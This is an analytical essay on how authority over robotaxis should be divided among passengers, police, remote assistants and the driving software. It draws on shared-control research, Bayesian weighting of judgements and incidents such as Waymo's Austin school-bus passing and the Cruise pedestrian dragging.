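One argument against giving passengers more authority is that some of them are asleep. Transport Topics reports that Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. Only about 3 per cent of such calls end with a trip to hospital, but dispatchers have to treat a call as a possible heart attack if the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. One Los Angeles passenger woke to find firefighters opening the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. Others are drunk,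 and some may want to cause trouble. Tesla bars children under 13 from the Cybercab, but teenagers can misuse a control too.

The software can't reliably tell these people from a sober adult with a good reason, so any authority it gives that adult also goes to them. Passengers' decisions can also endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk, such as a cyclist in a tight gap in traffic that a passenger who is late for a flight might want the car to take.

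These objections are much stronger against letting passengers choose manoeuvres than against letting them choose trips. A drunk passenger who picks the wrong destination mostly wastes his own time. According to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*, a Tesla robotaxi tried to drop a passenger 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times, and support staff took several minutes to redirect it. The passenger should have been able to redirect it himself. Passengers should also be able to make the car more cautious, for example by keeping it off freeways, but not less cautious.

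### Getting out in traffic

Suppose a robotaxi stops in the middle lane of a city road at night and waits for a remote assistant. Traffic passes on both sides at 35 mph. The passenger, a sober adult, wants to get out.

Waymo's help page and Zoox's manual both tell passengers to stay inside with their seat belts on after an unexpected stop. This is usually good advice, because passengers are probably in more danger walking across a lane of traffic than sitting in the car. The car's body protects them, and they can't see what is coming as well as its sensors can. The company put them in this position, so it has a duty to help them out of it safely.

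A passenger who wants to get out when the company thinks she should wait may have a reason the company can't see. She may smell smoke, or be having a panic attack. It is also her life, and a company that keeps the doors locked because it thinks it knows better is holding her against her will. A taxi driver in the same situation would urge her to wait, but few people think he should be able to stop her by force.

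Her choice also affects other people. A cyclist could hit the open door, or a driver could swerve to miss her and hit someone else. Their safety is a better reason to delay her than her own, because she can accept a risk for herself but not for them.

The delay can be short. At 35 mph, a car 100 metres behind reaches her door in just over six seconds. The robotaxi could keep the door shut for that long, tell her why, switch on its hazard lights and offer to move to the kerb. Electrek (2023) reported that Waymo's cars already warn passengers about approaching cyclists and show a symbol on the roof to warn others that a door may open.

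The passenger should decide whether to leave, though the car may delay opening the door for a few seconds. If there is smoke in the cabin, even that delay is too long, and a mechanical release should open the door immediately. If the passenger is very drunk or a child, support staff have more reason to try to keep them inside and to send someone quickly.

A passenger also has to know that she can leave. The Daily Dot reported on passengers who said Waymo let them out only after they threatened to livestream on social media. Waymo disputed this and said the car had pulled over beside a pavement, where the passengers could have got out at any time. Even if Waymo is right, they evidently didn't know how to use the door.

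### Choosing the car's ethics

Some philosophers and lawyers would go further and let passengers decide whose safety the car should favour when it can't protect everyone. In 2014, the philosopher Jason Millar imagined a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child falls in its path. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compared this to medicine, where doctors don't make grave decisions about a patient's life without her consent. He argued that an engineer who settles the matter in advance makes a deeply personal moral choice on the passenger's behalf.

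Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed a device based on this idea in *The Ethical Knob* (2017). The passenger turns a dial between an altruistic setting, which favours other people, and an egoistic one, which favours the passenger. The middle setting gives everyone equal weight.

A simple version of the rule multiplies the passenger's chance of death by a weight and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Suppose swerving has a 10 per cent chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 30 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. With equal weights, the car swerves, because 10 is less than 30. If the passenger counts her own life four times as heavily, swerving scores 40, and the car goes straight.

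Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller replied in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. They describe a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each passenger faces a risk of 10 deaths per billion trips when all cars are impartial. A selfish setting lowers a passenger's own risk by 1, while everyone else's selfish settings together raise it by 3. Her risk falls to 9 if she alone switches, but rises to 12 if everyone does. Switching back alone would then raise it to 13, so nobody does. Gogoll and Müller therefore want one compulsory setting that minimises harm across everyone.

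If selfish settings protected passengers more than they endangered them, passengers as a group would gain and would face no dilemma. Pedestrians and cyclists would lose either way, because they can't choose a setting. A taxi company could even sell the selfish setting as a premium ride, letting richer passengers buy safety at the expense of people on foot.

Millar's comparison with medicine fails for the same reason. A patient who refuses treatment decides about her own body, but the passenger in the tunnel case also decides about the body of the child in the road. An altruistic setting, which puts other people's safety before the passenger's, avoids this objection if she is alone in the car, but not if her own child is riding with her.

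Car software can rarely predict who will die, so Millar's tunnel case matters less than it seems. But the weights a car gives to its passengers' safety and other people's could also affect ordinary driving, such as how much room it gives a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. Letting each passenger set those weights is therefore more dangerous, because it would shift risk onto strangers on every trip. Millar is still right that engineers shouldn't settle the weights privately. The public should have a say in them, and passengers should be able to read them before they ride.

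### Police, firefighters and road workers

Someone directing traffic has a better claim to command the car than a passenger, because he is responsible for everyone at the scene. In 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs the incident from a bystander's video. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. About 30 seconds later, he got into the front seat. With Waymo's help, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage.

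Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police say the delay had no serious consequences. But the officer had the legal authority to move the car and couldn't do so until a company employee gave him the means. He could not have driven a Cybercab away because it has no steering wheel, so the police would depend on Tesla's remote staff or a tow truck.

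In a July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The cars do sometimes respond correctly. According to a Waymo spokesperson cited by Teslarati, one car that met police at a parade pulled aside, turned round and left the blocked lane within 90 seconds.

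A car can also obey an officer and then stop obeying too soon. On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's filing, reports that crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

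A human driver would know that the order to stop still applied when a lorry passed in front of the officer. The software apparently followed the signal only while the officer was in view. Uber's software in Tempe similarly discarded its earlier observations. An order to stop should stand until the officer waves the car on. If the officer has left, the car needs another way to determine whether it can go, such as contacting a remote assistant.

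Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, more than four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. The Straits Times reports that the update is meant to improve how the cars respond to police and other emergency personnel at junctions. The recall over police hand signals, which Waymo filed later in November, covers this fault.

#### Who may give the car orders

Police officers and firefighters should clearly be able to direct a robotaxi. Road workers with stop signs and school crossing guards should also be able to. Someone waving cars past a crash is a harder case, because they may just be a driver who got out to help. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, opinion writer Tsipursky (2026) argues that federal tests should cover when a person with legitimate authority can override the car.

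The car can look for a uniform, a reflective vest or a patrol car with flashing lights, but an impostor could buy a vest. The proof it requires should depend on how much harm obeying the order could cause. Anyone should be able to stop the car by holding up a hand, since it has to stop for people in its path anyway. The car should need better evidence before it follows a wave through a red light, such as a uniform and other traffic following the same signals, and it should still refuse to move if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It should require proof of identity before opening the doors or handing over the driving, because a false officer could harm the passenger.

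Police dispatchers could send some orders digitally, such as one keeping every robotaxi off a street where there has been a shooting. That might have kept the Waymo away from the ambulance without an officer having to scan anything. But someone who stole a dispatcher's credentials could stop cars across a city, so each order should cover a small area, expire soon and leave a record.

All the companies should use the same method for immobilising their cars. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, told Bloomberg that a firefighter with a four-minute response time is not going to look up which company's car is in the way and how to immobilise it.

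## The case for weighing human and machine judgements together

A party with the final say can make a mistake that another party would have caught. Waymo's software drove into closed freeway lanes that an attentive driver would probably have recognised. In the Austin school bus case, a remote assistant's wrong answer let a car drive on after it had correctly stopped. Weighted co-decision could catch such mistakes because neither the human nor the machine would decide alone.

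As far as outsiders know, no commercial robotaxi uses a rule that weighs human and machine judgements together. But the American companies gave Senator Markey no formula for how their software uses advice from remote assistants, so a company could already be weighing that advice.

Existing definitions allow human and machine judgements to be weighed together. Aurora's reply to Senator Markey's office cites a 2023 industry guideline that makes the automated driving system (ADS) responsible for the manoeuvre, and a weighting rule could run inside the ADS. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that J3016 defines remote assistance as "information or advice". A remote worker's answer that only shifts the software's estimate is clearly information under that definition.

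### Different mistakes

Weighing human and machine judgements together helps only if people and machines make different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition programs label the same 4,800 distorted photographs. In some, at least four of five programs recognised a bird or an oven, but at most one of six people did. In others, all six people confidently recognised a car or a cat, but at least four of the programs got it wrong.

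The researchers also estimated how closely two judges' confidence rose and fell together from picture to picture. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people or two programs, but only about 0.4 between a person and a program.

A second opinion is worth more when it is less correlated with the first. In their model, pooling two equally good judges with correlation ρ multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio of the evidence by √(2 / (1 + ρ)). Two people with a correlation of 0.7 gain about 8 per cent, while a person and a program with a correlation of 0.4 gain about 20 per cent. The gain would be 41 per cent for independent judges and zero for two who always agreed. A robotaxi company would have to measure the correlation for its own software and staff, because results from photographs of objects such as ovens are a poor guide to judgements about traffic.

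In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that combining judgements helps only if the parties find different cases difficult and each is right more often when it is more confident. They add that the gain can disappear when one party is far better than the other, since a party that is never wrong doesn't need help. A robotaxi therefore has little reason to ask anyone how far away a cyclist is, because its laser sensors measure that, but more reason to ask what a road worker's wave means.

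### Blending steering commands

The simplest way to combine two drivers is to average what they do with the steering. Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, studied this for a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The driver turns the steering wheel, and a computer mixes her input with its own:

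u = λ_A u_A + λ_D u_D, where λ_A + λ_D = 1

The car receives the steering input u, which combines the automation's input, u_A, and the driver's, u_D, using the non-negative weights λ_A and λ_D. If λ_D is 1, the driver has full control, and if λ_A is 1, the automation does.

Suppose the driver sees an obstacle that the software has missed. She steers 10 degrees to the left, while the software steers straight ahead. If her input has a weight of 0.3, the car steers only 3 degrees to the left. She would have to steer about 33 degrees to get the 10 she needs.

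Li and colleagues found the same problem in simulations at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). When the driver and the automation had the same target path, giving the automation more weight kept the car closer to that path and reduced the driver's effort. When the driver tried to steer round an obstacle that the automation had not detected, the extra weight pulled the car back towards its original path. With a fixed weight, better path-following therefore makes it harder for the driver to avoid obstacles the automation misses.

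One proposed system switches the weights automatically when the driver disagrees with the car. The software predicts how she would steer if she agreed and compares this with her actual steering over the last second. If the average difference passes a threshold, her weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7. In a simulation, the switch came one second after she changed her mind, by which time the car had travelled 20 metres. Her steering input also dropped abruptly at the switch. The simulated driver was a mathematical model, so real people might adapt less smoothly.

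In *haptic* shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel when they conflict, which she can't do in this system. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving simulator experiment in which drivers felt less strongly that the car understood them when those forces conflicted more. They still had a stronger sense of having enough control and of working together with the car under haptic control than when control passed back and forth. That part of the analysis was exploratory, and it concerns what drivers felt, which may differ from how safely they drove.

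Another method weights each party's goal instead of averaging their commands. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) scales the importance of the driver's goal by a number α between 0 and 1, and the automation's by 1 − α. Steering control passes gradually to the driver as α rises. But both parties still turn the same wheel, so their forces can cancel out if they steer in opposite directions.

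### Two safe plans and one crash

Suppose a crate one metre wide lies in the middle of the lane, and the car is two metres wide. The driver plans to pass with the car's centre two metres to the left of the crate's centre, while the software plans to pass two metres to the right. Either path leaves half a metre to spare, but averaging them with equal weights sends the car straight into the crate.

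Unequal weights barely help. The car must be at least 1.5 metres off centre to clear the crate, so one party would need more than 87.5 per cent of the weight, which would leave the other with almost no influence.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, shows formally that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe, because averaging allows each party only one plan. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, proposes keeping several possible plans for each party and choosing the pair that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement. A driver who slightly prefers the left-hand path might also accept the right-hand one, so the software could choose it without overruling her.

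Trautman's method also covers a driver who looks up from her phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. None of the software's plans steer into oncoming traffic, so her input has no effect. The method depends on a good model of what the driver, the car and everyone nearby might do next, and Trautman accepts that nobody knows the full model in advance. His driving examples are thought experiments.

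Some conflicting commands can't sensibly be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a person who commands a robot to go up while the software commands it to go right. If one party wants a robotaxi to wait beside a school bus and the other wants it to pass at 20 mph, averaging the two would make it pass at 10 mph, which neither wanted.

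A robotaxi should therefore settle on a manoeuvre with the human before it blends their commands. Once both have chosen to pass the crate on the left, averaging a 40-centimetre gap with a 60-centimetre one does no harm. A remote assistant sends no steering commands, so the manoeuvre is the only thing she and the car can decide together.

### Pooling judgements about the facts

The right manoeuvre often depends on a fact, such as whether a school bus is signalling. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can combine two opinions about that fact.

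*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) describes a way to combine judgements when a machine gives probabilities and a person gives only an answer. For each possible truth, the method multiplies the machine's probability by how often the person gives the answer they gave when that is the truth, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The machine's probabilities need correcting first, because modern image-recognition programs tend to be overconfident. In one example, a program's corrected probability that a photograph showed a bear was 0.78. A person said it was a dog, and the combined probability of a bear was still 0.74.

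When there are only two possibilities, the calculation is easier with *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a designer can add up the evidence and give each piece a weight.

Suppose the car's software puts the probability that a school bus is signalling at 0.8. The car sends the question to a remote assistant, who misses active signals 5 per cent of the time and correctly reports inactive ones 98 per cent of the time. She answers that the bus is not signalling. She is about 0.051 times (0.05 / 0.98) as likely to give that answer if the signals are on as if they are off.

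| | Odds that the bus is signalling | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's estimate | 4 | +1.39 | 0.80 |
| The assistant's "no" | multiplies the odds by 0.051 | −2.98 | |
| Both together | 0.204 | −1.59 | 0.17 |

Her answer turns a probable "yes" into a probable "no". A car that acted only on the more likely answer would now drive past the bus.

But passing a signalling bus is a worse mistake than waiting needlessly. Suppose it is 1,000 times worse. Passing then has an expected harm of 0.17 × 1,000, or about 170, while waiting has an expected harm of 0.83, so the car should wait. It should go only if the odds that the bus is signalling are below 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

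The assistant's "no" would justify going only if she missed at most about one in 4,000 active signals (4 × m / 0.98 = 1/1,000, where m is her miss rate). Even if she missed none in testing, the company would need about 12,000 tests with active signals to be reasonably sure that her miss rate was that low.

With these error rates, her "no" still changes the decision from waiting to going if the car's own estimate of the chance that the bus is signalling is already low, between about 0.1 and 1.9 per cent. Above that range, the car should wait for better evidence, which usually means waiting for the bus to leave. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for the Austin case.

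### When both look through the same cameras

The calculation assumed that the two judgements were independent given whether the bus was signalling. When it is signalling, the assistant must be no more likely to miss the signal in scenes that confuse the software than in other scenes. Kerrigan and colleagues also make this assumption, and they found only weak dependence in their two sets of photographs.

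Assuming that the human and software judgements are independent is less safe for a robotaxi, because the remote assistant sees the street through the car's own cameras. Low sun that washes out the red lights lowers the software's estimate and also makes the assistant more likely to answer "no". Her answer then partly repeats evidence that the software has already counted.

A simple correction is to give her evidence less weight. If the car counts only half of it, the log-odds become 1.39 − 1.49, or about −0.10. Her "no" then lowers the probability that the bus is signalling to about 0.47, which is almost even, instead of 0.17.

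The discount of one half is arbitrary. To find the right one, a company would have to check how often its assistants are wrong in scenes its software also gets wrong. People and software can judge the same images differently, and Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.4 between people and programs that had looked at the same photographs.

Asking more assistants helps less than it seems to. If three of them answered "no" independently, the probability would fall to about 0.05 per cent, which is low enough for the car to go. But all three would be looking at the same glare and could miss the same lights.

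The company can make the remote assistant's answer more independent of the software's by asking what the bus's lights are doing, without suggesting an answer, and by having her reply before she sees the software's estimate. Waymo's 3D display of what the software has detected may help her understand a street, but it may also lead her to repeat the software's mistake.

Her 5 per cent miss rate also has to come from scenes like those the software asks her about. Most of these are hard to read, so a rate measured on clear daytime video would make her seem more reliable than she is.

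### What should change the weights

The right weight to give human and machine judgements can change from one question to the next. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, distinguishes fixed weights from those that adapt continuously. The difficulty with adaptive weights is choosing what they should adapt to.

Two research groups base the division of control on danger but reach opposite conclusions. In *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024), Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues give the automation more authority as danger rises. If the driver pulls out to overtake when another vehicle is close, the automation resists her with up to 8 newton-metres of torque on the steering wheel. If a motorcycle enters the car's lane less than 50 metres away, the limit rises from 3 to 12 newton-metres, enough to override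 her. They tested the system with eight people in a driving simulator.

In *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021) describe a system that predicts where its steering will take the car in the next half second. The closer that path comes to the edge of the safe area, the less authority the automation keeps and the more the driver has to steer.

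Each design makes sense for the failure its designers had in mind. Marcano and colleagues assume the driver is making the mistake, while Huang and colleagues assume the automation is. Danger alone does not show whether the driver or the automation is wrong, so a weighting rule also needs evidence of that, such as a faulty steering motor or a driver looking at her phone.

Uncertainty is a more direct guide to how much weight each judgement should get. In *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015), a robot had to put a peg into a hole. When the error in its target position grew large, the robot failed more often than it succeeded on its own, but it kept succeeding when an operator could intervene. However, software can be certain and wrong, so a robotaxi that has not recognised a closed lane would not lower the weight of its own judgement in response.

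Delay should lower the weight of a remote assistant's answer, because the scene may have changed since she saw it. Suppose that in one out of ten cases in which the bus is signalling now, the signals came on after the picture she judged was taken. Her chance of saying "no" when the bus is signalling then rises from 5 to about 14 per cent, and the probability that the bus is signalling after she says "no" is 0.37 instead of 0.17. The car can calculate this if each answer includes the time of the picture it refers to.

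A safety driver's attention matters most when she doesn't act. Her not braking is some evidence that the road is clear, but only if she is watching it. A rule that counted her inaction as agreement while she looked at the centre console would not have made the Tempe crash less likely. With a camera that tracks her eyes, the system could give her inaction no weight whenever she looks away.

Track records are harder to use fairly. If an assistant has missed 5 active signals out of 100, her true miss rate could be from about 2 to 11 per cent, so the company would do better to pool results from many assistants for each type of question than to give each person her own weight. A personal weight would also act as a secret performance score. An assistant might not know that her answers had almost stopped counting, and might rely on the car to act on a warning it would ignore.

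### Anyone may stop the car

Setting the weights takes a lot of measurement, and people may not know how much say they have. An asymmetric veto is simpler, because anyone with a role in controlling the car may stop it, but moving off requires agreement. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* includes a guideline to allocate authority clearly, which a veto does better than a numerical weight.

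The school bus example leads to almost the same arrangement. If the assistant says "yes, it is signalling", her error rates imply that the odds of the bus signalling should be multiplied by 47.5. The car should then go only if its own estimate of that chance was below about 1 in 47,500 before she answered, so her "yes" nearly always stops it. Her "no" lets the car go only when the software already rates signalling as very unlikely. When one mistake is far worse than the other, a well-designed weighting rule behaves much like an asymmetric veto.

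Joint decisions have a precedent in aviation. In its February 2026 letter to the companies, Senator Markey's office compares remote assistants to airline dispatchers, who work from the ground and decide on routes and altitudes jointly with the captain. Those decisions mostly leave time for discussion. There is usually time when a robotaxi is stopped too, but not while it is moving.

Requiring the software and the assistant to agree before the car proceeds can greatly reduce missed signals, but it increases needless waits. Suppose the software misses 2 per cent of active signals and the assistant misses 5 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 active signal in 1,000. If the assistant misses every signal that the software misses, the figure is back to 2 per cent. Suppose also that the software reports 3 per cent of inactive signals as active, and the assistant 2 per cent.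 Since either can hold the car, it waits needlessly at about 5 per cent of inactive signals if these mistakes are independent.

If a car requests remote help because its software can't resolve a situation, it may never move if the software must also approve the whole decision. Requiring each party to approve only what it can judge avoids this problem. When cones block the lane, for example, the remote assistant can confirm that the lane is closed and that crossing the centre line is acceptable, while the software confirms that there is no oncoming traffic. The companies' systems already work roughly this way when an assistant proposes a path.

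The bus case is different because both parties are judging the same fact and the car has evidence against the assistant's answer. The car should stay where it is, look again from a slightly different angle if it can, and pass the question to another person.

The software's veto can also be wrong. Trautman describes a robot in a corridor where a crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and sends the robot straight ahead. A collision guard rejects the command because people are still in the way. The robot instead creeps along the wall and gets caught at the edge of the moving crowd. A guard on a robotaxi should therefore hold an instruction that is unsafe now and check it again a few seconds later.

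### When stopping is the danger

Standing still is often unsafe, but an asymmetric veto treats it as the safe choice. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that stopped in bad places or failed to respond to people. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency has reported repeated stops in front of buses, light rail and streetcars.

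In the collection, the harm from a stop usually falls on people outside the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. The collection can't show how often stops do harm, because nobody reports the uneventful ones. Tandon and colleagues want cars to interpret gestures and spoken instructions from people with authority, which would reduce the harm a veto does.

The rule also needs limits. A veto should stop the car from entering danger but never from leaving it. If a robotaxi has stopped on a railway crossing, it must be able to drive off without waiting for anyone's agreement. On a freeway, a passenger's or assistant's veto should make the car slow down and leave the road at the next safe place, because stopping in the lane could cause the crash the veto was meant to prevent. A veto should also expire after a short time unless someone renews it, so that a car isn't left blocking a street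 when an assistant moves on to another request.

In the weighted version, the harm assigned to waiting can rise while the car stands still. In the bus example, at a probability of 0.17, waiting would have to become about 200 times worse to be as bad as passing. Blocking an ambulance might be that serious. Even then, the car should first look for a third option, such as moving to the kerb to let the ambulance through without endangering the children.

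### Who decides what a mistake costs

A company can measure how often its assistants miss a bus's flashing lights, but it can't determine by measurement alone whether passing the bus is 100, 1,000 or 100,000 times worse than waiting needlessly. That ratio depends partly on facts, such as how often a car that passes a signalling bus hits a child. It also depends on a value judgement about how much delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk, and someone must have the authority to make that judgement.

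The choice of ratio matters as much as any of the error rates. At a ratio of 100, an assistant who misses one in 400 active signals is good enough to release the car, but at 10,000 she can miss only about one in 40,000.

Counting a wrongful pass as 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait may be less cautious than it sounds. If a needless wait lasts one minute and one in every 10,000 wrongful passes kills a child, this ratio treats a child's death as being as bad as 10 million minutes of waiting, or about 19 years. Many people would find that far too low, but they can object only if they can see the ratio.

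The rule that a car must never pass a signalling bus is a good one if the car knows what the bus is doing. A car that is never quite certain has to pass at some level of doubt, or it would never pass any bus. In setting that level, its designers choose how much worse a wrongful pass is than a needless wait, even if they never write down a ratio. If they let the car pass at a 1 per cent chance that the bus is signalling, they are treating a wrongful pass as at most 99 times worse than a needless wait.

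The company is a poor choice to set the ratio alone, because it loses money when its cars wait and doesn't bear the physical risk when they go. Passengers are no better placed, because here too they would be shifting risk onto strangers. An assistant with a queue of requests shouldn't have to set it either, which is another reason to ask her what the lights are doing rather than whether the car may go. If she answers "yes" whenever she is in doubt, and the software then applies its own 1,000 to 1, the car counts the same caution twice.

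Legislators have already made part of this judgement. Texas requires drivers to stop for a signalling school bus however late they are, which rules out a low ratio. For other situations, a public regulator could set a minimum ratio for each kind of harm after hearing from the people who bear the risk, including parents, cyclists and ambulance crews. Companies could be more cautious than the minimum, as long as they also counted the harm their stopped cars cause. These ratios should be public, as should the weights used for different people's safety, so that a parent can find out how much certainty is required before a robotaxi drives past a school bus.

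## Whether human and machine together decide better than either alone

Every rule for combining judgements assumes that a person and a car together make fewer bad decisions than either would alone. Whether that is true is the main factual dispute about who should control a robotaxi. Joint decisions have to be better than those of the more accurate of the two. If the software would be right 95 times in 100 and the remote assistant 80 times, joint decisions that are right 90 times improve on the assistant's, but people on the road would be safer if the company let the software decide alone.

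### What each position predicts

People who want the car to have the final say should expect remote advice to prevent few harmful mistakes and the software to reject most wrong advice. If they are right, a fleet without advisers would get stuck more often but would not crash more often.

The case for remote staff assumes that they answer the questions the software sends them more accurately than the software's own best guess. People's general skill at reading streets isn't enough to show this, because the questions come from scenes that are hard for the software and may be hard for people too.

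If safety drivers improve on the car's decisions, some of the takeovers they make without a request from the car should turn out to have prevented a crash, even late in a testing programme.

Supporters of weighted joint decisions should expect the human and the machine to make mistakes in different situations, and expect that a rule can determine which one to trust when they disagree.

### The bus on East Oltorf Street

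In the Austin school bus case of January 12, 2026, a joint decision went wrong at about 7:55 am, in clear weather and on a dry road. The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, and the Waymo was approaching in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes. No barrier or median divides the street there.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it after the robotaxi stopped. The robotaxi sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and another car passed it on the right before the agent in Michigan answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it did the same.

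The software did better than any of the people until it got the answer. Five human drivers had a direct view of the bus and passed it, though some may have seen the signals and ignored them.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Low sun may have washed out the picture, because the robotaxi was facing east less than half an hour after sunrise. The agent may also have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus wasn't signalling. The prompt combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

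The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. An ordinary network delay probably wasn't the cause, because Waymo's typical delay for U.S.-based staff is a fraction of a second and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

Markey's staff think the Austin case casts doubt on all seven companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and they are right to doubt the general claim. It may still be true that the software refuses any path that would hit something it can detect, but the danger beside a school bus is a child still hidden by the bus. To reject the "No", the car would have had to treat its own evidence about the flashing lights as a reason to stay stopped, even with an empty lane in front of it.

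### Waymo's other bus passings

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents of Waymos illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

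Many of the earlier incidents had a different cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes 12 citations, dated between September 25 and November 14, 2025, to a software error. The cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, then moved off to clear the road because the software determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo does not mention remote staff in its explanation.

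The rule about not blocking buses had been in the software for some time, but it caused trouble only after a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September and identified the first known incident on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo updated every affected car between November 5 and 17.

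If those cars had waited for a person to confirm that the bus had finished loading, that person would probably have kept many of them stopped. In January, asking a person had the opposite effect. This is some evidence that people and software make different mistakes, as weighted co-decision requires. But the weights can become outdated when the software changes. A company that set them using its software's accuracy around school buses in July would have given the software too much weight by late September, after the August release.

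Waymo and its critics disagree about whether human drivers are any safer around school buses. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company was confident that its safety around school buses was superior, and cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Koopman estimates, in a self-described back-of-the-envelope analysis, that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

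The raw violation counts aren't a fair comparison, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. A fair one would divide each group's violations by the number of times it met a bus with its stop arms out. Peña said that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure could include buses that weren't stopped.

The federal inquiries are still open. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and citations depend on someone noticing the violation. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement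 cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on people seeing the violations happen.

When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. Koopman expected 12 to 24 months. The most useful finding for the dispute about joint decisions would be how many of the violations after the fix followed an answer from remote staff. If the January 12 case was the only one, the main problem is still the software, but if there were many, Waymo has been replacing the software's mistakes with human ones.

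A better source of information might help more than either human or machine judgement. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking services to keep its cars away from school buses. A signal from the bus would be even better, because it would not depend on the car's cameras.

### A red light and a dragged pedestrian

The Austin mistake had a precedent in January 2024, when a remote operator's incorrect command sent a Waymo through a red light and a moped rider fell. Koopman, citing a Forbes article for the operator's role, says there were no reports of injuries. It isn't clear what colour the software thought the light was, so nobody outside the company can say whether it followed the command despite good evidence that the light was red or had no such evidence.

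In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software misdiagnosed the crash and pulled the car over without waiting for remote staff, dragging her about 20 feet.

| Case | Who was wrong | Whose decision took effect | Who might have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | The software, about what had happened in the crash | The software's | Remote staff, if the car had waited |
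| Waymo, January 2024 | The remote operator, about a red light | The operator's, carried out by the software | The software, if it could read the light |
| Waymo, January 2026 | The remote assistant, about a bus's signals | The assistant's, carried out by the software | The software, which had already stopped |

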